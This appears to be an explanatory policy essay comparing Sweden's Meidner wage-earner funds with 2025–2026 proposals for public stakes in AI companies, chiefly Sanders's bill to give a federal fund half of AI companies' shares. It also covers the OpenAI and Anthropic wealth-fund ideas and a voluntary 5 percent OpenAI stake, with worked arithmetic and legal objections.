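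In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. By then, the company might be powerful enough to overturn or ignore its promise. Huang and Manning would rather spread ownership, computing power and skills before that happens, for instance through policies that give more people a stake in AI companies.

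To show how little the clause would achieve, Huang and Manning calculate that a company whose profits equal 10 percent of world output would give away about 1.81 percent of those profits. They misread the published scale, under which the company would owe about 1.81 percent of world output, or 18 percent of its profits. The clause is ten times as generous as they suggest, but the owners would still keep 82 percent of the profits and all of the votes. Huang and Manning also expect governments to break up or nationalise such a company before the clause took effect, as happened to earlier monopolies. This is hard to reconcile with their fear that nobody could hold the company to its promise, since a government strong enough to break it up could probably also enforce a contract against it.

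O'Keefe and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. They present the clause as one tool among several, support public solutions, and admit that the clause probably can't deal with a company that deliberately breaks its commitment. They also sketch a version in which the company would issue new shares to a non-profit organisation once its profits or market value passed a threshold. This uses dilution, as Meidner did, but it is voluntary and the transfer would still come late, whereas the Meidner Plan would have begun transferring ownership with a company's first profits. O'Keefe and colleagues name corporate practice, public policy and philanthropy as their models, so the similarity appears to be a coincidence.

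### Wealth funds in the AI companies' own proposals

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of nine policy ideas for different levels of economic disruption. One option, if AI causes dramatic job losses, is for governments to use sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned, to acquire stakes in AI. The aim would be to influence the industry and distribute its wealth more equally. Anthropic noted that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. It did not explain where governments would find the money or who would vote the shares. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company again listed wealth funds, along with equity sharing, as possible responses to "unprecedented" unemployment.

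OpenAI went a little further in April 2026 by calling for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Gardels quotes the passage on the fund at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and the industry to agree on "how to best seed the Fund". The passage doesn't mention voting rights. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

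Critics thought this vagueness was convenient for OpenAI. *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Who would pay for a fund depends on the missing details. If the fund buys AI shares with tax money, as the Swedish funds did after 1983, taxpayers bear the cost and existing shareholders receive the full price, whereas existing shareholders bear the cost if companies must issue the shares for free.

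Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately proposed a mechanism much closer to Meidner's. As Gardels reports it, companies above a certain valuation would give a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. If the shares were newly issued and the fund never sold any, it would own half of each company after about 28 years, compared with 35 years under Meidner's plan at a 10 percent profit. Companies without profits would have to contribute too. A company valued at twenty times its yearly profits would give up shares worth half of those profits, whereas Meidner asked for a fifth.

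Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, suggests another version in ImpactAlpha's interview *Joseph Blasi*. He proposes state and national AI funds, modeled mainly on Alaska's fund and financed by several sources, including bonds and a tax on the industry's use of electricity and the internet. The funds would also ask AI companies for stock options worth 1 percent of their equity each year. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it normally carries no vote until the holder uses it. Blasi insists that his plan is not public ownership. The first payments would go to people whose jobs AI had affected.

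None of these AI proposals mentions Meidner, and writers who apply the Meidner Plan to AI companies by name are hard to find. Furendal discusses the modern economy in general, and Barenberg discusses pension funds. Even Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed a tax on AI companies payable in new shares, don't mention Meidner in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. Their proposal became the basis of a bill that Sanders introduced in June 2026.

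## The 2026 bill for half of AI companies' shares

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that AI companies should pay an equity tax, in shares instead of cash. An income tax raises nothing from a company that makes a loss, and fast-growing technology companies often make losses for years. Issuing new shares also shrinks every existing owner's percentage of the company, including that of foreign owners the US government can't easily tax, such as Saudi Arabia's state fund. Shares also come with votes, which the professors hoped the public would use to make companies take discrimination and other harms more seriously.

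Companies would pay this tax only once. A yearly tax, even at a low rate, would eventually give the public a controlling stake, which Meidner's group wanted but Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not.

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. He kept the single payment but set the public's stake at 50 percent.

### What the bill would do

The tax would apply to any company or partnership with receipts of more than $200 million a year from AI. Because the test uses receipts instead of profits, it would include companies that lose money. The bill covers four kinds of business:

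- AI data centres
- chips and other computing equipment for AI
- developing, distributing or selling AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations
- researching or making advanced robots

Each company would have to issue enough new shares to leave the Treasury with half the total. A company with 100 existing shares would issue 100 more. The new shares would match the existing ones class by class, so a founder whose special shares carried 60 percent of the votes would end up with 30 percent. If the company later issued a share to an investor or an employee, it would have to issue another to the fund.

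Many AI businesses belong to larger companies. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would make those companies split off their AI business within 90 days. The new AI company could not run or finance other kinds of business, or share directors with them. Google, for instance, would have very little time to separate its AI models from a search engine that uses them.

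Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by the leaders of the two houses of Congress. One commissioner would represent labour, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. The bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

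With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. If a company bought back even a few shares from its private owners, the fund would hold more than half of the remaining shares and could then pass such decisions alone.

The bill cites funds in Texas and Alaska as precedents, and refers to more than 100 sovereign wealth funds. Sanders's office adds Norway in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Neither document mentions Sweden's wage-earner funds, and neither does the article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who rely mainly on public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. They acknowledge that those funds buy their shares, and call acquiring shares through a tax the most unusual part of their proposal, though Meidner's group had proposed something very similar 50 years earlier.

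### Meidner's formula and an AI company

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and earns $10 billion a year in profit. Under Meidner's plan, it would owe the fund 20 percent of that profit, or $2 billion, in new shares. The percentage of the company that these shares represent depends on how they are priced.

| Rule | Fund's stake after one year | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Meidner Plan, shares priced at market value ($1 trillion) | 0.2 percent | about 347 years |
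| Meidner Plan, shares priced on book equity of $100 billion | 2 percent | about 35 years |
| Meidner Plan, company makes a loss every year | none | never |
| 2026 bill | 50 percent | immediate |

Book equity is the value of a company's assets in its accounts, minus its debts. Using book equity to price the shares gives the fund ten times as many for the same $2 billion. Those shares would be worth almost $20 billion on the market, about twice the company's whole profit, so Meidner's asset method would cost this company's owners far more than the fifth of profits it was supposed to take.

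The 347-year figure assumes that the company's value stays at 100 times its profits. Investors pay such a price because they expect profits to grow. If the ratio fell to 20 after ten years, the fund would own half the shares after about 78 years in total.

Another practical problem is that Meidner's formula would give the public nothing while a company is losing money, even if the company becomes enormously valuable in that time. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, according to a New York Times report that Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite. More recent accounts should become public when OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, which both were preparing to do in mid-2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026).

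### A claim based on data instead of wages

Meidner based the funds' claim on wage restraint. The bill instead calls AI a "public resource" whose value comes from people's books, code, conversations and other work, which companies used without permission or payment.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz offer some evidence that this material is valuable. They cite a Norwegian study in which models trained on copyrighted works outperformed those trained only on public-domain works. They also note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books, or around $3,000 a book. They think similar claims by website owners could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate is shaky, since the settlement concerned pirated copies of books, while AI companies collected most web pages from sites that anyone could read.

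Even if the public deserves something for its data, it is hard to justify this bill on that basis. Nothing in the argument explains why the share should be half. People all over the world wrote the training data, but only people in the United States would benefit from the fund.

The argument also fits most of the fund's holdings poorly. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the covered businesses must be worth about $14 trillion. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to list at about $1 trillion each, so half of each company's shares would together be worth about $1 trillion. The other $6 trillion would presumably come mostly from chipmakers and the AI businesses of large technology companies. Chipmakers profit from the demand for AI, but they did not use other people's writing to make their chips.

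The bill also gives employees none of the votes that Meidner reserved for local unions. AI companies have few employees for their size, but many of those employees own shares in their employer, so they would be among the people paying the tax. Labour's formal role would be limited to one of the seven commissioners and a requirement that the commission consult the Secretary of Labor.

### Could the fund pay everyone $1,000?

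Sanders's office says a 5 percent dividend from the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is about $1,030 each for 340 million people. But *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the money would also support health care, education and housing. If everyone received $1,000, little would be left for those programmes.

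The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year, minus running costs, but says these payments must not require the sale of shares. The obvious source is therefore dividends. Because private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion.

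That is 5 percent of their value. A company worth 20 times its yearly profits would have to pay out all its profits, leaving nothing to invest. The company in the example above, worth 100 times its profits, could pay only 1 percent even if it paid out all of them. If all the covered companies were like that, the payment would be about $200 a person. Chipmakers with large profits could pay more, but $1,000 looks unrealistic as a regular payment from dividends in the fund's early years.

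In an essay on the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could also borrow against its shares or regularly sell some of them. The bill may allow voluntary sales, since it says only that payments can't require them. The professors add that sales would not dilute the fund's influence, but many years of sales would. A fund that sold 5 percent of its shares every year would own about 30 percent of each company after ten years. Borrowing would let the fund keep its votes, but funding ten years of payments this way would create $3.5 trillion of debt before interest. That debt would be safe only if the shares kept rising in value.

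### Objections and replies

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property for public use, and owners would argue that this tax is such a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares doesn't confiscate anyone's existing shares. They also point to a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, treating the shells as ordinary goods, much like money. The Court hasn't decided whether company shares can be treated the same way, and the argument is harder to make for shares that don't trade on a stock exchange. Courts are also more likely to find a taking when a measure targets a few owners instead of a broad group.

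A second, possibly more serious legal problem is that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states according to their population, which would be practically impossible for a tax on a few AI companies. Sanders's bill calls the tax an excise, which is exempt from this rule. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax looks more like a property tax in its economic effect. They think it is far from certain how widely the rule applies.

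Investors might also put less money into AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that this would happen, but consider it a smaller problem than the harms of AI. In theory, a one-time tax on existing shares need not discourage new investment much if investors believe it will never be repeated, but the bill also taxes shares issued later.

Suppose the $1 trillion company, now half owned by the fund, raises another $10 billion by selling shares. It must give the fund as many shares as it sells. The new investors will insist on $10 billion worth of shares, so the earlier private owners lose about $5 billion, and the fund gains the same amount. In effect, half of all new money raised this way would go to the fund. Meidner's funds would instead have paid for their part of ordinary share issues, like other investors.

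The separation rule would make this worse. In early 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest up to $320 billion in AI that year, and they could draw on profits from their other businesses. After a split, their AI companies would lose access to those profits and need more money from outside investors. They could borrow instead, but this would add to their risks.

The bill tries to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid it. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US tax law would often still treat it as American, for example if the old shareholders kept a majority. This would do little about new AI companies founded in other countries.

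Another objection, from Kimball (2026) in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, is that the plan would give the government a reason to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. But the public's shares would also lose value, and people who relied on a yearly payment might oppose safety rules that reduced it. This conflict already exists to some extent because the government taxes company profits, but a half share and a yearly payment to every voter would make it much stronger.

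A related worry is political control of the commission. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and expect it to resist political pressure. The bill has real safeguards, since the president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or poor performance, and the commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. But if one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would draw up all seven lists and its president would choose from them. The four-seat limit would still leave that party a majority. Whoever controlled the commission would have great influence over the main AI companies at once, although the bill bars the commission from coordinating how they compete.

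Simpler tools could achieve some of the same aims. A higher tax on profits would raise money without giving the government votes, although it would miss companies that make losses. Safety regulation can apply to every company directly, whereas a director has to persuade a board. A government could also build its own AI models, which would give the public full control of at least one system and avoid a court fight over private shares, but this would need a lot of public money and give the public no share of private companies' profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz favour combining their tax with regulation and ordinary taxes, and argue that only ownership gives the public both a share of the gains and a voice inside the companies. That is a good reason for the public to own some shares, but it doesn't show that the public needs half of them, and their own article argued for a smaller stake.

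The two professors expect the bill's cost to fall mainly on wealthy shareholders. Much of it probably would, but public pension funds own shares too. In 2023 New York State's main pension fund had about 43 percent of its assets in listed shares, according to figures in the professors' article. If those included shares in the covered companies, retired public employees would bear some of the cost of a fund meant to help people like them.

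### The voluntary alternative

President Trump had started discussing public stakes before Sanders introduced his bill. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 he planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them. His administration had already acquired stakes in Intel and IBM. After Sanders announced the bill, Altman met him and agreed with some public ownership in principle, but not 50 percent. Trump and Altman then indicated that they were working on a voluntary scheme.

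On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5 percent stake. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports that the talks came amid growing concern in Washington about the misuse of advanced models and about whether Americans would share in the industry's wealth. Under the proposal, other leading AI companies would also put 5 percent of their shares into a government fund modelled on Alaska's. It was unclear whether those companies supported the idea.

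The stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would come to roughly $6 a person. The stake is also small compared with what Altman proposed earlier, which was for companies to hand over the same percentage of their shares every two years. But the government would receive the shares for free, whereas it paid $8.9 billion for its 10 percent of Intel.

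Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach a form of corruption, in which companies give away shares to hold off regulation. They expect the government to end up with non-voting shares or a claim on revenue, on privately negotiated terms that a later administration could cancel. They offer no evidence of an actual trade, but the timing makes their concern reasonable, because the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model while the company was discussing a gift of shares. As NBC Palm Springs notes, a deal on this scale would probably need an act of Congress, so legislators could settle the voting rights in public.
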